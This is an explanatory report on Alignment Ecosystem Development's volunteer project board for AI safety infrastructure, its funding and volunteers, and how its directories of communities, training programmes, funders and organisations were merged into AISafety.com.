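# Alignment Ecosystem Development's volunteer project board for AI safety infrastructure

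## What is the project board, and what has it listed?

The project board is a public list of AI safety infrastructure projects that need volunteers or an owner. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a volunteer group that is now a small nonprofit, has kept the list since about 2022, first at alignment.dev and now on the projects page of AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for the field. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. One part of it, alignment, concerns how to make such systems pursue the goals that people intend. People in the field use "infrastructure" to mean the ordinary web work done alongside the research, such as keeping lists of courses, funders and events current, running sites where newcomers ask questions, and gathering published papers in a form that software can read. AED also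 builds and maintains this infrastructure. Its founder goes by the name plex online.

plex's idea of what such work should achieve appears in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, a topic page on a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. In the text, which he last edited in June 2022, fieldbuilding means improving the "alignment ecosystem": telling new people about the risk, connecting them with resources, teaching them the existing literature, supporting those who already contribute, and keeping the funding systems in order. A programmer or an organiser with a few free hours a week could help with most of this without doing any research. plex described AED's list in just those terms, as projects where "volunteer-scale efforts could shift the needle".

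Each entry on the board has a name, a description of two or three sentences, a contact and a status, which is Active, Seeking owner or Paused. Volunteers browse the list and email the contact, as AISafety.info's *Volunteer* recommends. *Introduction to AI alignment ecosystem*, an invitation to a talk, describes the projects as "joinable or foundable", which matches the two main statuses. Volunteers can join an Active project, while a project marked Seeking owner is usually an idea that nobody has yet agreed to lead.

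### What AED built and what it only advertises

AED built few of the projects on its board. On a fundraising page, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) listed ten projects as its own record and five more that it "partner[s] with and support[s]". AED's role varies even among the ten. It built and maintains a directory of AI safety communities, a set of flashcards about organisations in the field, and ea.domains, a list of reserved web addresses. For a site about training programmes, it supplied only the front end, which uses a database from another organisation, AI Safety Support. It also took over managing an index of local groups from Julia Karbing.

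The partner projects have their own leaders. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, leads AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about the subject. AI Safety Quest, which advises newcomers, received more help from AED than the other partner projects, including incubation, advice and fiscal support. Everything else on the board is a listed project, which AED advertises but did not build and does not otherwise support.

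These divisions have changed over the years, and AED's people have not always described them the same way. *12 months funding for 3 people to work full-time*, a Manifund funding application from around the end of 2023, lists AI-Plans, a site that collects and scores alignment plans, as a partner. The 2024 division omits it. AED's general donation page includes AISafety.com and AISafety.info among its "current key projects" without naming who leads them. plex has written that his years of self-funded work "produced" both sites, but Elverlin (2024), *AISafety.com*, the post that announced that site, credits Søren Elverlin as project owner and funder and plex as one of about seventeen volunteers. The 2024 division is more careful and safer to follow, except that AED now maintains AISafety.com itself, according to the group's own entry in *In-person AI safety communities*.

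On that basis, about seven of the 38 projects on the board in March 2026 belonged to AED or its partners. AISafety.com and the monthly opportunities call were AED's own. According to plex, AED also maintained the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of alignment writing for use by software. AISafety.info, AI Safety Quest, AI-Plans and EA Gather, an online coworking space, were partner projects at some point. The remaining 31 were listed projects.

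### From reserved domains to a list of projects

The board's forerunner was a collection of web domains. In 2022 plex heard that a squatter had registered a domain relevant to the field to sell it at a markup. He expected squatters to notice the growing interest in AI risk, so he bought 25 domains and held them for anyone who could put them to use. The first year cost him about $200, and he expected to pay closer to $500 a year once the introductory discounts ended. He thought this would be worthwhile if it kept one or two wanted names from squatters.

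Eleven of the 25 names had a note beside them, and most of the notes suggested things to build. plex suggested a conference at aisafety.global, a funder at aisafety.fund, an organisation for entrepreneurs at aisafety.ventures and some kind of peer-to-peer network for researchers at aisafety.network, with question marks after most of these. The index was meant to protect names, but it also served as an early wish list for the field. Under its terms, which resembled the later board's, plex would point a domain at the servers of anyone with a halfway decent plan and give them the name once they had built something useful with it.

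He then turned the index into a database at ea.domains, with a form through which other holders could offer names. By then he had spent $544.14 on the domains in the database, $1,542.62 on domains for other projects, and a few dozen hours of work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement for doing good as effectively as possible, shared 215 names that it had registered but was not using. Some were of little use because CEA had apparently asked someone to register a name for every topic tag on its forum, including tags for existing organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières. CEA also offered to hold plex's names, which would save him the renewal fees, though one of its staff warned that it had earlier lost a couple of domains transferred to it, seemingly because nobody had set up the renewals properly.

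The projects that emerged only loosely matched plex's suggestions for the domain names. His note for alignment.courses was "List of all training programs", but that list was created at aisafety.training, using AI Safety Support's database. He suggested using aisafety.quest for something like Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. The name went instead to AI Safety Quest, whose volunteers give one-to-one advice by video call and help people form study and project groups. The domain aisafety.world, which had no note, became the address of a map of the field's organisations after plex wrote up a prize for such a map and Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, funded it. In *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, the map's maker thanks plex for getting the project started.

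AED built aisafety.careers, an overview of organisations for people who hoped to become researchers, at the request of Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the research training programme MATS. In listing the site, plex noted that 80,000 Hours, the best-known careers adviser in effective altruism, was happy for others to work in the same area. The site remained unlaunched. When a commenter on Manifund doubted that money was the obstacle, plex answered that the site mostly needed writing and editing, that volunteers had made some progress, and that a full-time contractor would be much faster. In 2024 AED still gave the same reason, the lack of someone to handle the content, and added that the researcher Vael Gates had expressed interest. EigenKarma Network, a system that AED listed as a work in progress in the same application, is missing from the 2024 account of its projects.

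The board began as a database. An early advertisement, EA Opportunity Board's *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects (Various Opportunities)*, describes "a table of projects" that readers could also open in Coda, an online document and database tool. AED used alignment.dev as the board's public address. The board had moved to AISafety.com by 17 May 2024, when Elverlin announced the new site. The site's credits include a list called "AI Ecosystem Projects", adapted from AED's. Bryce Robertson, the project manager of AISafety.com, took on much of the upkeep. In an undated comment, Robertson confirmed that the team was still maintaining "the AI safety part of the database" and that it was now on the AISafety.com projects page.

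That phrase suggests a second predecessor. Joe Rogero kept a separate public database, *EA and AI Safety Projects*, with forms for submitting ideas and for volunteering, and Robertson may have meant this database rather than AED's table. Either way, AISafety.com became the single address. In late 2026, a newer advertisement on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, with the same title as the old one, sent volunteers there.

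### The list in 2026

Two copies of *Volunteer projects* from 2026 show the full board. The copy from 29 March lists 38 entries, of which 18 are Active, 16 Seeking owner and 4 Paused. The one from 25 April lists 34, of which 17 are Active, 14 Seeking owner and 3 Paused. The April copy lacks the opportunities call, a proposed leaderboard of memes about existential risk, a fund to help people in poorer countries travel, and Third Opinion, a nonprofit that wanted help with social media.

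Both copies are preview builds, trial versions that developers generate before they publish a change, and both bear the line "Last updated: 24 March 2026". The April build was plainly unfinished, since its team page, *About us*, has placeholder Latin where plex's biography should be. Its shorter list therefore doesn't show that AED removed four projects that month. The counts below come from the March copy, which is fuller.

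| Contact | Active | Seeking owner | Paused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Existential Safety | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Bryce Robertson | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 24 other people and groups | 17 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| All entries | 18 | 16 | 4 | 38 |

Two contacts, Robertson and an organisation called the Center for Existential Safety, are listed for 11 of the 16 projects marked "Seeking owner". The other 24 contacts have one entry each, mostly for projects already under way. Robertson manages the site, so his name may simply mark ideas that have no other sponsor. Either way, the "Seeking owner" entries are not a survey of what the field lacks.

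About twenty of the 38 projects are websites, databases or software. This fits the AISafety.com homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, which describes the board as a place to "build online tools". The rest include written guides, a translation project, proposals for networks and cohorts of people, a campaign for a global moratorium on large AI training runs, and a scheme for off-grid houses in places that might withstand a global catastrophe.

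The statuses can also be misleading. The Alignment Research Dataset is Active, yet its description includes the sentence "Currently needs someone to maintain it." The label may be fair in the sense that the software still runs. Stampede, a framework for chatbots on the messaging platform Discord, is also Active but needs a new developer to take over. TRecursive, a set of tree-like maps of AI safety research, is Paused, but its founder is short of time and wants someone to continue it independently. Counting these three, half the projects on the board were looking for someone to take charge. AlignmentSearch, a chatbot that draws on the dataset, is also Active, although its description presents it chiefly as the foundation of a later chatbot.

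Five of the Active entries list a project but include no request, so visitors have to work out what help it could use.

The team knew that labels of this kind go out of date easily. Robertson (2025), in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, wrote that maintenance had until recently been "largely ad hoc" and published a schedule to replace it. For the projects list, Robertson planned to do a general sweep every three months and to ask the owners of active projects for news every six months. The plan is sensible, but the request goes only to projects already labelled Active. A proposal without an owner depends on the general sweep, and it can stay on the page for years because it has no one to report that it has failed.

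### Some of the entries

AI Safety Feed is the most finished project on the board. It is a working website that gathers posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Substack newsletters and other sources, and uses AI to summarise them, tag them and rate their novelty. Matt Brooks is the contact. It is one of the five Active projects with no stated need, and the AISafety.com team chose it as the featured project on a build of their homepage. The board also lists the Unified AI Safety feed as Active, for which John Beshir wanted web developers, designers and people who understand recommender systems. Unlike AI Safety Feed, it adapts to each reader, with the aim of intellectual growth. Even so, two people were building feeds of AI safety writing at the same time, and volunteers would have had little information to help them choose between the two.

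Madhusudhan Pathak proposed a PhD pairing platform where people who want to do a doctorate in AI safety could find supervisors, and supervisors could find students. Demand from supervisors is a guess, as the entry reads "presumably also supervisors seeking PhD students". A matching site is of little use until both groups join, so it would be hard for a volunteer to start one alone. Robertson's entry for PhD cohorts is much simpler. Someone would bring each year's applicants together in a Slack or Discord group to research programmes and share what they found. This would need no new software and no supervisors. Neither idea had an owner in either copy of the list.

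Robertson is also responsible for the alignment transcription service, which is listed as paused. The project's rationale is that some approaches to alignment involve teaching machine learning systems about the subject so that they can help with it. These systems learn from text, but much of what researchers know comes out in conversations that nobody writes down, so transcripts would add to the available training material. Software can now do most of the transcription, so the remaining obstacle is probably getting researchers to agree to record and release their conversations. The project description doesn't cover consent.

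Politicians on AI Safety is also marked Paused, apparently for a different reason. Liam Robins's project is a nonpartisan website that tracks political candidates' positions on AI, sorted into mundane, geopolitical and existential risks. He sought help with web development and research. The board therefore uses Paused for both a website that had been built and a transcription service that may never have started. Delay would not make the transcription service less useful, but the tracker loses value with every election it misses, and a volunteer who revives it has to redo the research.

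The seven proposals from the Center for Existential Safety are the most ambitious on the list and, to judge by their status, the least successful at finding people to work on them. For the "Most Likely Ways to Die" campaign, an owner would build a "research-based" website ranking the likeliest causes of death for an average person alive today, in coordination with an existing project called How We Die. The proposal already gives the expected result, with rogue AI and bioweapons developed by AI "likely" at the top and familiar causes lower down. But the ranking would depend on estimates for events that have never happened, for which there are no mortality statistics and much disagreement, so a volunteer who did the research honestly might not get the order the campaign needs. Another proposal is a "Lifetime Contribution" score, which would count the hours a person has put into reducing catastrophic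 risk and treat the total as a rough objective proxy for foresight, agency and altruism. Hours are easy to count, but they measure effort, and someone can spend many of them on a bad plan.

Another difficulty with the more modest unclaimed proposals is that something close to them often exists. Agustín Covarrubias's entry for a searchable list of quotations about AI safety points to a similar page by the campaign group PauseAI. In one entry, Robertson proposes an international organisation modelled on ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, perhaps with a shared database. The Center for Existential Safety wanted a test of how well people understand AI risk, and referred to two quizzes by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. It also wanted a calculator that would let the public use existing models of existential risk. In each case, a prospective owner would have to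 decide whether a second version was worth the time before writing to the contact.

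## How were volunteers found, organised and paid?

Volunteers could email a project's contact without meeting anyone else from AED. AED also held a monthly online meeting, called the opportunities call, where people pitched projects and listeners chose which to join.

plex addressed his invitation to the third call to software engineers, entrepreneurs, communicators and volunteer organisers who wanted to "help save the world". He offered no pay. Volunteers would do work that might reduce the risk from AI, and they would gain a track record "as someone who follows through and builds valuable things". This was a sensible offer to programmers with no research background, who need some evidence of commitment when they later apply for a job or a grant in the field. Its value depended on the project getting finished, though, and people who took on an idea with no owner ran a larger risk of having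 nothing to show for their time.

The invitation to the third monthly call is undated. In mid-June 2022 plex was still preparing the group for software engineers that these calls were meant for, so the third call probably took place in the last few months of that year.

Newcomers typically heard about AED through a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum or came across the board itself, then joined AED's chat server and attended the next call. Each project pitch on the call lasted about five minutes. plex wanted projects where a developer could make a difference in a few hours a week, and volunteers could join one they liked on that part-time basis.

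People with an idea filled in a form on Airtable, an online database service, and opened a discussion thread under "project-ideas". They didn't have to lead the project, because plex also welcomed ideas that AED could offer to its volunteers. This probably explains some of the ownerless entries on the later board, since the people who suggested them may never have meant to build them.

The calls and the work between them took place in EA Gather Town. Gather is a browser-based virtual office where users move small figures around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. The people running the space gave AED its own area. plex said he would be there while he worked on his projects and that anyone could drop by for an unplanned working session. Volunteers, who were spread across time zones, could ask the founder a question without booking a meeting.

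The calls later stopped. The March 2026 copy of *Volunteer projects* lists the opportunities call as Paused, with Robertson as its contact, and gives no date or reason for the pause. The call's description still invites people to "come along". Without the call, volunteers choose from short written descriptions and have to email a stranger to learn more. They also can't hear several project leads in one evening and judge which seem likely to finish.

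### From a private Slack to public listings

AED's first meeting place, an invitation-only group on the workplace chat service Slack, was closed to most newcomers. The fieldbuilding page on LessWrong mentioned it in June 2022 as a group for people working on the alignment ecosystem. To join, they had to send plex an overview of their involvement, so a programmer still looking for a project would have had little to write.

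At about the same time, plex was preparing to help launch two more groups, one for software engineers who wanted to help with alignment and one for grantmakers who could prove they had directed at least $10,000 to the field. He wrote that neither was polished enough for a big announcement, but that people already convinced of the idea could join early. He also recruited in other people's groups, and reported finding "a great designer/programmer" for one of his alignment projects through a Slack for creative people and communicators in effective altruism.

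plex soon turned against Slack itself. It hid messages after three months unless a group paid $8.75 per user per month, which he considered hostile to open communities. At that price a group of 100 people would pay $10,500 a year, a heavy cost for volunteers with no budget. He preferred Discord, a chat service with no such charge, and said he was leading an effort to move other groups there. AED's own server is on Discord. The change also removed the need to describe one's involvement to plex before joining, so people could look around before they had done anything.

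Launch posts for finished projects also brought in readers. Elverlin's *AISafety.com*, which announced the new site, invited readers in its credits to join AED's Discord "for discussion and other projects". It also asked for smaller contributions that didn't require joining, such as reporting a fault in the site's tracker or leaving a comment.

Much of the recruiting was more personal than this. When a forum user was looking for help with a project, plex suggested that someone drop by one of the monthly calls. When another wanted to make something like AED's map of organisations, plex offered to share the code and invited them to come and talk at AED. There was also an introductory conversation with plex on Google Meet about current and future projects. The organisers didn't plan to record it.

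Listings on the Effective Altruism opportunities board could reach people who had never read plex's comments, but they described the work less well. The older listing tagged AED's table of projects as an internship, a part-time role and an independent project, among other things. It named nine relevant aptitudes, including forecasting and information security, though few of the projects needed either of those two. The newer listing is more specific, asking for software engineers, communicators and generalists. Yet it is tagged "Full-time" as well as "Volunteer", although AED had always asked for a few hours a week and the description calls the opportunities flexible. An AI system wrote the text, according to a notice beneath it. Readers who want a salary can follow a link to AISafety.com's page of paid jobs, most of which are with other organisations.

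### Building first

plex paid for most of the early work himself. In its 2024 appeal, Alignment Ecosystem Development described the group as "primarily self-funded" for most of its history. He was also supporting other people. When he published his list of reserved domains, he said he would gladly accept "retrofunding", meaning payment for work already done, for that project or his other self-funded ones. But he asked donors to send the money to one of his existing grantees, since that was more tax-efficient than paying him.

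So plex built first and was open to payment afterwards. His forum comments on careers and donations help to explain why. He argued that people who expect dangerous AI soon should give much less weight to benefits that would come after it arrives. His example was someone who expects it in seven years and plans to spend six of them building career capital in a job with little impact. He advised moving as quickly as possible into work that helps, either research or "building and maintaining infrastructure". He was writing about careers, but the same reasoning counts against spending months on a grant application for a website that a volunteer could build in a few weekends.

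He also thought well of impact markets, a proposed system in which investors pay for a project at the start and funders buy the credit later if it turns out well. He told someone helping to set them up that it seemed a great place to be, as long as the world had at least a few years left. Such a market would have given people like him a more dependable way to recover their costs than relying on the goodwill of forum readers.

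plex later argued in a comment that small donors can think more carefully about each dollar than a large fund can, and that applicants have less reason to tailor their pitches to them. Small donors may also know the people involved, so they can back projects that are too early or speculative for a grantmaker. But donors who give within their own network will tend to miss capable people outside it, and many of the volunteers AED hoped to attract were newcomers.

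Building before seeking funding has clear advantages for websites, because they are cheap to make and a funder can look at the finished site instead of a proposal. But most volunteers can't afford to work for months on the chance of being paid later. The approach also suits launching a site better than maintaining it. A directory needs corrections every month for as long as it exists, and there is no obvious point at which a donor would pay for them.

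It also works poorly for sustained writing. Around the turn of 2024, plex suggested sponsoring a "distillation fellow" at AISafety.info to help supply aisafety.careers, a site that AED had built but could not fill with content. The fellow would be paid to condense research into readable explanations. Both sites would use these automatically, so one salary would serve two projects. By then, he was looking for money in advance.

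### Grants and donations

AED's first large grant paid for maintaining infrastructure as well as building it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave AED about $99,000 in October 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure*. Longterm Wiki is a secondary database that rounds its figures, so the exact award may differ slightly. The grant was large for the fund. Its own report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), records 141 grants worth $5.36 million, or about $38,000 each, and the fund turned down roughly four in five applications.

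AED wanted more staff than this would pay for, so it applied to Manifund for money for three full-time posts. The 2024 fundraiser was similarly meant to let some volunteers "take on full-time roles", and it had raised $13,965 towards a milestone of $15,000. The total was about a seventh of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. It might have covered a contractor for a few months, but it was far short of a full-time salary in most rich countries. In a separate appeal to donors, *Join Judd to support Alignment Ecosystem Development*, Rosenblatt called the work "quite neglected" and argued that substantially more people could be doing something meaningful in AI safety.

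The next large sum came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for AED's general support. Ashgro, a charity that handles money for such projects, was to receive it. The total includes $10,000 that the fund had already awarded AED as a speculation grant, a kind of advance.

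AED's $91,000 probably reflects strong support from one or two of the fund's evaluators rather than broad backing. The evaluators, called Recommenders, each estimate how much good an applicant would do with successive amounts of money. They discuss and revise their estimates, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund groups the evaluators into tracks with different priorities. The six in the Main Track accounted for $86,000 of AED's money, and the three in the Freedom Track for $5,000. In 2025 the fund also simulated an extra evaluator by averaging the views of all the others, and that evaluator's allocation to AED was zero. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) said that its system generally favours applicants who excite at least one evaluator over those whom everyone mildly likes.

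The grant was also small for that round. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was listed for about $1.3 million. Another of plex's projects, the Agent Foundations Field Network, was listed for $244,000 across two entries for research. The evaluators were evidently willing to fund infrastructure, and plex's work, with grants several times the size of AED's.

None of these grants names AISafety.com as the recipient. When the site launched in May 2024, Elverlin was paying for it himself on what he called a "shoestring budget", and the team did not accept donations. Two years later, the draft of *About us* put the site's funding at about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's 2025 list has no separate entry for AISafety.com, so this is probably AED's $91,000, rounded up.

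"Annual" also makes the income sound more regular than it was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no grant to AED or AISafety.com, and neither does the fund's list for late 2023. Each round also requires a new application. For 2026 the fund set a deadline of 22 April and expected to announce its main recommendations in September, which left the salaries at AISafety.com uncertain for much of the year.

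AISafety.info does appear on the earlier lists. It is a separate project from AISafety.com, though the similar names make it easy to confuse their funding. In late 2023 AISafety.info had two entries, of $97,000 and $99,000, through Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn largely financed. In 2024 the fund recommended $47,000, less than the $60,000 it had already awarded as a speculation grant. The two Lightspeed grants and the speculation grant total about $256,000, compared with about $190,000 for AED's two known grants.

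### Volunteers and paid staff

The credits for the 2024 launch of *AISafety.com* listed 18 volunteers and four other people with specific roles: Elverlin; Melissa Samworth, who designed the site and built the front end; Robertson, who handled testing and resources; and someone called nemo, who led the back-end work. Two years later, *About us* described a nonprofit with "1.25 salaried employees" and more than 30 volunteers. Its four core members were Elverlin, Samworth, Robertson and plex. nemo was no longer among them, and Elverlin now did back-end development as well as leading the project.

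Only two people drew a salary, one full-time and one part-time, so at least two of the four core members were unpaid. The $100,000 budget also had to cover hosting and other costs, so pay came to at most $80,000 for a full-time post, which is modest for a software developer. At that rate, the three full-time posts in the Manifund application would have cost more than twice the budget.

The rise from 18 volunteers to more than 30 is harder to interpret. Volunteers tended to contribute "on a project-to-project basis", mostly in development, design and user research, so the later figure may include people who did one task and left. Neither the launch credits nor *About us* has figures for hours worked or how long people stayed. Thirty volunteers would supply more labour than the paid staff if each gave two hours a week, but if each helped for only one afternoon, their work spread over a year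 would average less than one full-time week per month.

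## Which directories were built, and how did they become AISafety.com?

Until 2024 the directories that now make up AISafety.com were separate sites. The site aisafety.community listed discussion groups, aisafety.training listed courses and conferences, aisafety.world mapped the field's organisations, and aisafety.video listed videos. AED did much more of the work on some of these sites than on others.

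### Communities

The communities list was AED's own idea. Groups for people interested in AI safety were appearing online and in cities around the world, and the team thought a single document listing them would be useful and easy to make. Volunteers built it in Coda, which also held the early project board. Anyone with an account could add a group or correct the description of one they belonged to. plex and a co-author announced the list and thanked JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, who had provided the domain through ea.domains.

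According to a comment from someone at AED, LessWrong's moderators at first kept the announcement off the front page because they expected a living document of this kind to fall out of date. They later moved it there, and one reader mistook this for a second posting and guessed that most people had missed it both times. AED told the moderators that it considered the problem of outdated documents one of its top priorities and had shown that it was serious about fixing it.

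The list relied on outsiders to maintain it, but for a while nobody outside the team could save edits. One early user tried to add a chat server for MIRIx, a set of local study groups, and the entry vanished when the page reloaded. AED's maintainers thought the settings looked right, but the same fault appeared on a second account of their own. They wrote to the software company and considered moving the list elsewhere before they got editing to work.

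Once editing worked, people the team didn't know began adding groups. plex later reported 49 online communities and a new section of 12 student groups, which he had based on the list kept by AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. He was also talking to that list's maintainer about syncing the two lists automatically. Another reader had about 40 university groups to offer but wasn't sure they belonged, since most had no public web presence. Much of the other upkeep was tedious, such as moving a dead project to the bottom and adding a warning that the invitation link to EA Gather Town broke every month. The maintainers also won a $1,000 credit from the software company, enough for about three years of edit histories.

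The list is now a page of AISafety.com. Robertson added a map of more than 100 in-person groups, apparently on 13 May 2025, with some entries from a volunteer known as agucova. *Communities*, a copy of the page from about spring 2026, lists each group's platform, focus and activity level, from "Very active" to "Inactive". plex's old invitation-only Slack is listed as inactive, with a note to email him about joining.

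### Training programmes and events

AI Safety Support had kept the data behind aisafety.training for its own use in free career coaching calls. In *Announcing aisafety.training*, it opened the list to everyone, with a table of programmes, a timeline and a calendar of application deadlines. It wanted to spare applicants from relying on word of mouth and to let organisers see what else was happening before choosing their dates. Readers could report a missing programme through a form, email a correction, or subscribe to daily or weekly updates. AED's volunteers supplied the front end, and AED hosted the work on its Discord server.

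This list takes more effort to maintain than a list of communities, because an entry is useless to applicants once its deadline passes. AI Safety Support asked for helpers who could spend a few hours every week checking the places where organisers announce programmes.

A second site, aisafety.events, had its own newsletter. The team later merged it with the aisafety.training newsletter into a single weekly email, *AI Safety Events & Training*, and put a combined listing on AISafety.com. *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* describes the merger. The combined newsletter still had a live feed in June 2026.

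Until the summer of 2026, the combined page was "basically a collection of Airtable embeds", as the team put it in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* (2026). They then split it into one page for events and another for training, and began to include how hard each programme is to get into and what it costs or pays. They also added a list of recurring programmes, which readers had long requested. Someone planning a year ahead needs that list most, because a programme between rounds has no dates to announce, so it wouldn't appear among the upcoming ones.

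### The map

A forum user called Hamish made the map at aisafety.world for the prize that plex had written up. The map launched in 2023. He drew the field as an illustrated landscape, with places such as the Resource Rock. Visitors could hover over an organisation for a short description and click through to its website. The entries came from a spreadsheet, and people could correct them by commenting on the sheet, filling in a form or posting in a Discord channel.

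The prize paid for making the map but not for maintaining it. When a reader asked whether future work would be paid or voluntary, Hamish knew of no plans. AED took over the maintenance, and by 2024 AISafety.com had adapted the map along with other AED projects.

Robertson announced a second version of the map on 15 April 2025. It sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, each with its own area, and repeats the data in a searchable list below. Discontinued projects go to a "graveyard" because the team thought people would find them useful to see. Someone with an idea for a new organisation can check whether an earlier one tried it and closed.

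A reader soon asked why Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI, was missing from the map. Robertson replied that it was already on the site's funders page, and added it to the map. The directories were still separate databases even though they shared a site, so an organisation could be listed on one page and missing from another.

The map was still in active use in 2026. A copy dated 25 March includes notes that someone must have checked by hand, such as the remark that Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes last had a post in 2024.

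### Videos, funders and careers

Jakub Kraus, not AED, compiled the list at aisafety.video. It seems to have grown out of a Google document for student discussion groups, which contained YouTube channels, podcasts, suggested videos sorted by theme and a few discussion questions. The document's compiler planned to add more questions for the Michigan AI Safety Initiative. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety* refers readers to the list for more videos. The credits for AISafety.com's launch don't mention the list, but the site later added its own page of podcasts, newsletters, books and video channels, which covers much of the same material.

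AED maintained the list of funders, under the name Future Funding List, before AISafety.com adapted it. plex counts the list among the results of his self-funded work. Each entry briefly describes a funder and shows its type and whether it is taking applications. One reader asked Robertson to add each funder's approval rate for the past year, because people with families to support want to know their chances before they leave a job. Robertson put the idea in the team's feedback database but wondered whether low rates would discourage people. The 2026 copy of the list doesn't include approval rates.

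Samworth, who designed AISafety.com, is also organising a $1 million grant round with Matt Brooks and Anton Makiievskyi, according to *Find funding fast*, a post about new funding opportunities around Manifund. They hope to build a public repository of donation opportunities in AI safety, with each project's current funding needs, track record and endorsements, though much of that information goes out of date at least as quickly as grant deadlines do.

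AED never combined its careers overview at aisafety.careers with the other lists, because nobody took on the writing. AISafety.com meets some of the same need without requiring the team to write careers advice, through job listings from 80,000 Hours and a page of advisers who offer free calls.

### How AISafety.com came to hold them

Søren Elverlin had owned the AISafety.com domain for seven years before it began hosting AED's lists. According to *About us*, he founded a Danish AI safety group in 2016, bought the domain the next year, and runs a reading group that has met more than 300 times.

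Elverlin first used the name for a business. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes a plan to automate office work for companies with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in exchange for data that might help alignment research. He put the chance of success at 20%, invested about $55,000 and took no salary. Rob Miles was on the four-person team. Elverlin kept the company as quiet as he could to avoid speeding up AI progress, and this made it harder to find money and customers. By April 2023 the main customer had started a competing project, Microsoft was preparing similar products, and the data looked unpromising. He closed the business but expected the company to make a "substantial pivot".

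The new site opened in May 2024, about a year later. Elverlin and his co-authors described it in the launch post, *AISafety.com*, as a "list-of-lists", because people kept telling them that they couldn't find the right resources. A reader of AED's communities announcement had posted a first draft of something similar, an inventory of inventories for effective altruism, and asked for someone to own it. Elverlin was willing to own and fund AISafety.com.

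Most of the content already existed. The team adapted AED's communities list, map, project board, and events and training listings, along with a funding list AED maintained. They took the job listings from 80,000 Hours, adapted its introductory video with permission, and embedded a reading guide by Peter Hozák from AISafety.info. The new work was mainly designing the site and putting everything in one place. The site and AED have since grown closer, and Robertson, the site's project manager, now also leads AED.

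The team later said that the early site "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". A reader of the launch post had already asked for the menu to be put at the top of the page to save scrolling. By about December 2025, a redesigned homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, directed visitors to the page that suited their needs, such as finding a job, getting funding or joining a community. The redesign also made the ten resource pages easier to find from the top navigation. The team was considering a chatbot that would recommend resources based on a visitor's goals, skills and location.

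### Do the lists stay current?

The moderators' objection applies to every page on the site. The team first addressed it systematically with Robertson's maintenance schedule, published by mid-April 2025. It schedules the most frequent checks for the information that goes out of date fastest.

| Page | Planned checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | New listings twice a week; missing dates and changed deadlines every two weeks |
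| Funders | Whether applications are open every two weeks; full sweep every three months |
| Map | Broken links every month; full sweep every three months |
| Communities | Full sweep every three months; possibly a request to organisers every six months |
| Courses and advisers | Full sweep every three months |
| Donation guide | Broken links every three months; full review every six months |
| Jobs | Automatic updates from 80,000 Hours |

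These are minimums, and Robertson also adds entries as they come up. In forum comments, Robertson has repeatedly told people that their event, fund or group is now on the relevant page. Robertson wanted to copy project ideas from three posts but first asked their authors what they would change, since most of the posts were about two years old. Visitors can also propose entries through a "Suggest listing" button on each page.

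Regular checks matter most for the funders page, because some of its entries have deadlines. *Funding*, a developer's copy of the page that appears to date from spring 2026, lists 65 funders, 28 of them as accepting applications. Only four of the 28 have a closing date, and three of those dates are 2 February, 9 February and 8 March 2026. By mid-March the page would have listed three closed rounds as open, and a check every two weeks should have caught at least the two from February. But developers' copies can contain older data than the public site, so the public page may have been up to date. Other entries have clearly been updated, with Lightspeed Grants listed as inactive since its 2023 round and Coefficient Giving identified as the former Open Philanthropy.

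Visitors can't see any of this checking, which is a problem. One reader told Robertson he had been about to suggest adding a "last updated" line when he happened to notice the existing one, which he thought was badly placed. Robertson moved it to just below each page's title. The redesigned homepage shows these dates for nine pages, ranging from one day to one week old. A recent date may reassure visitors, but it doesn't show that the whole page was checked, since changing one entry out of a hundred is enough to update it.

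On balance, AED has kept the promise it made to the moderators. The communities list outlived its original software and grew, and the directories now have labels for inactive groups and funders, so visitors can tell which entries are still active. But the promise was hard to keep with volunteers alone. Regular checks began well after the lists were created, once Robertson was working full-time on AI safety.

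### Who uses the site

Similarweb (2025), which estimates website traffic from outside, put AISafety.com at 38,800 visits in October 2025, or about 1,250 a day. That is modest for a website but respectable for the field. The estimate was 279,500 for the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish technical work, 1.8 million for LessWrong, and 31,600 for the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. These estimates are rough for small sites, and they count visits rather than people, so a few hundred regulars who check the events page every day could account for a good part of AISafety.com's total.

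Many regular visitors also knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, according to the team's user research before the redesign. When the researchers showed them the others, they often found them useful. The team didn't say how many people it spoke to, but the finding counts against a central hope of the merger, that someone who came for one list would discover the rest.

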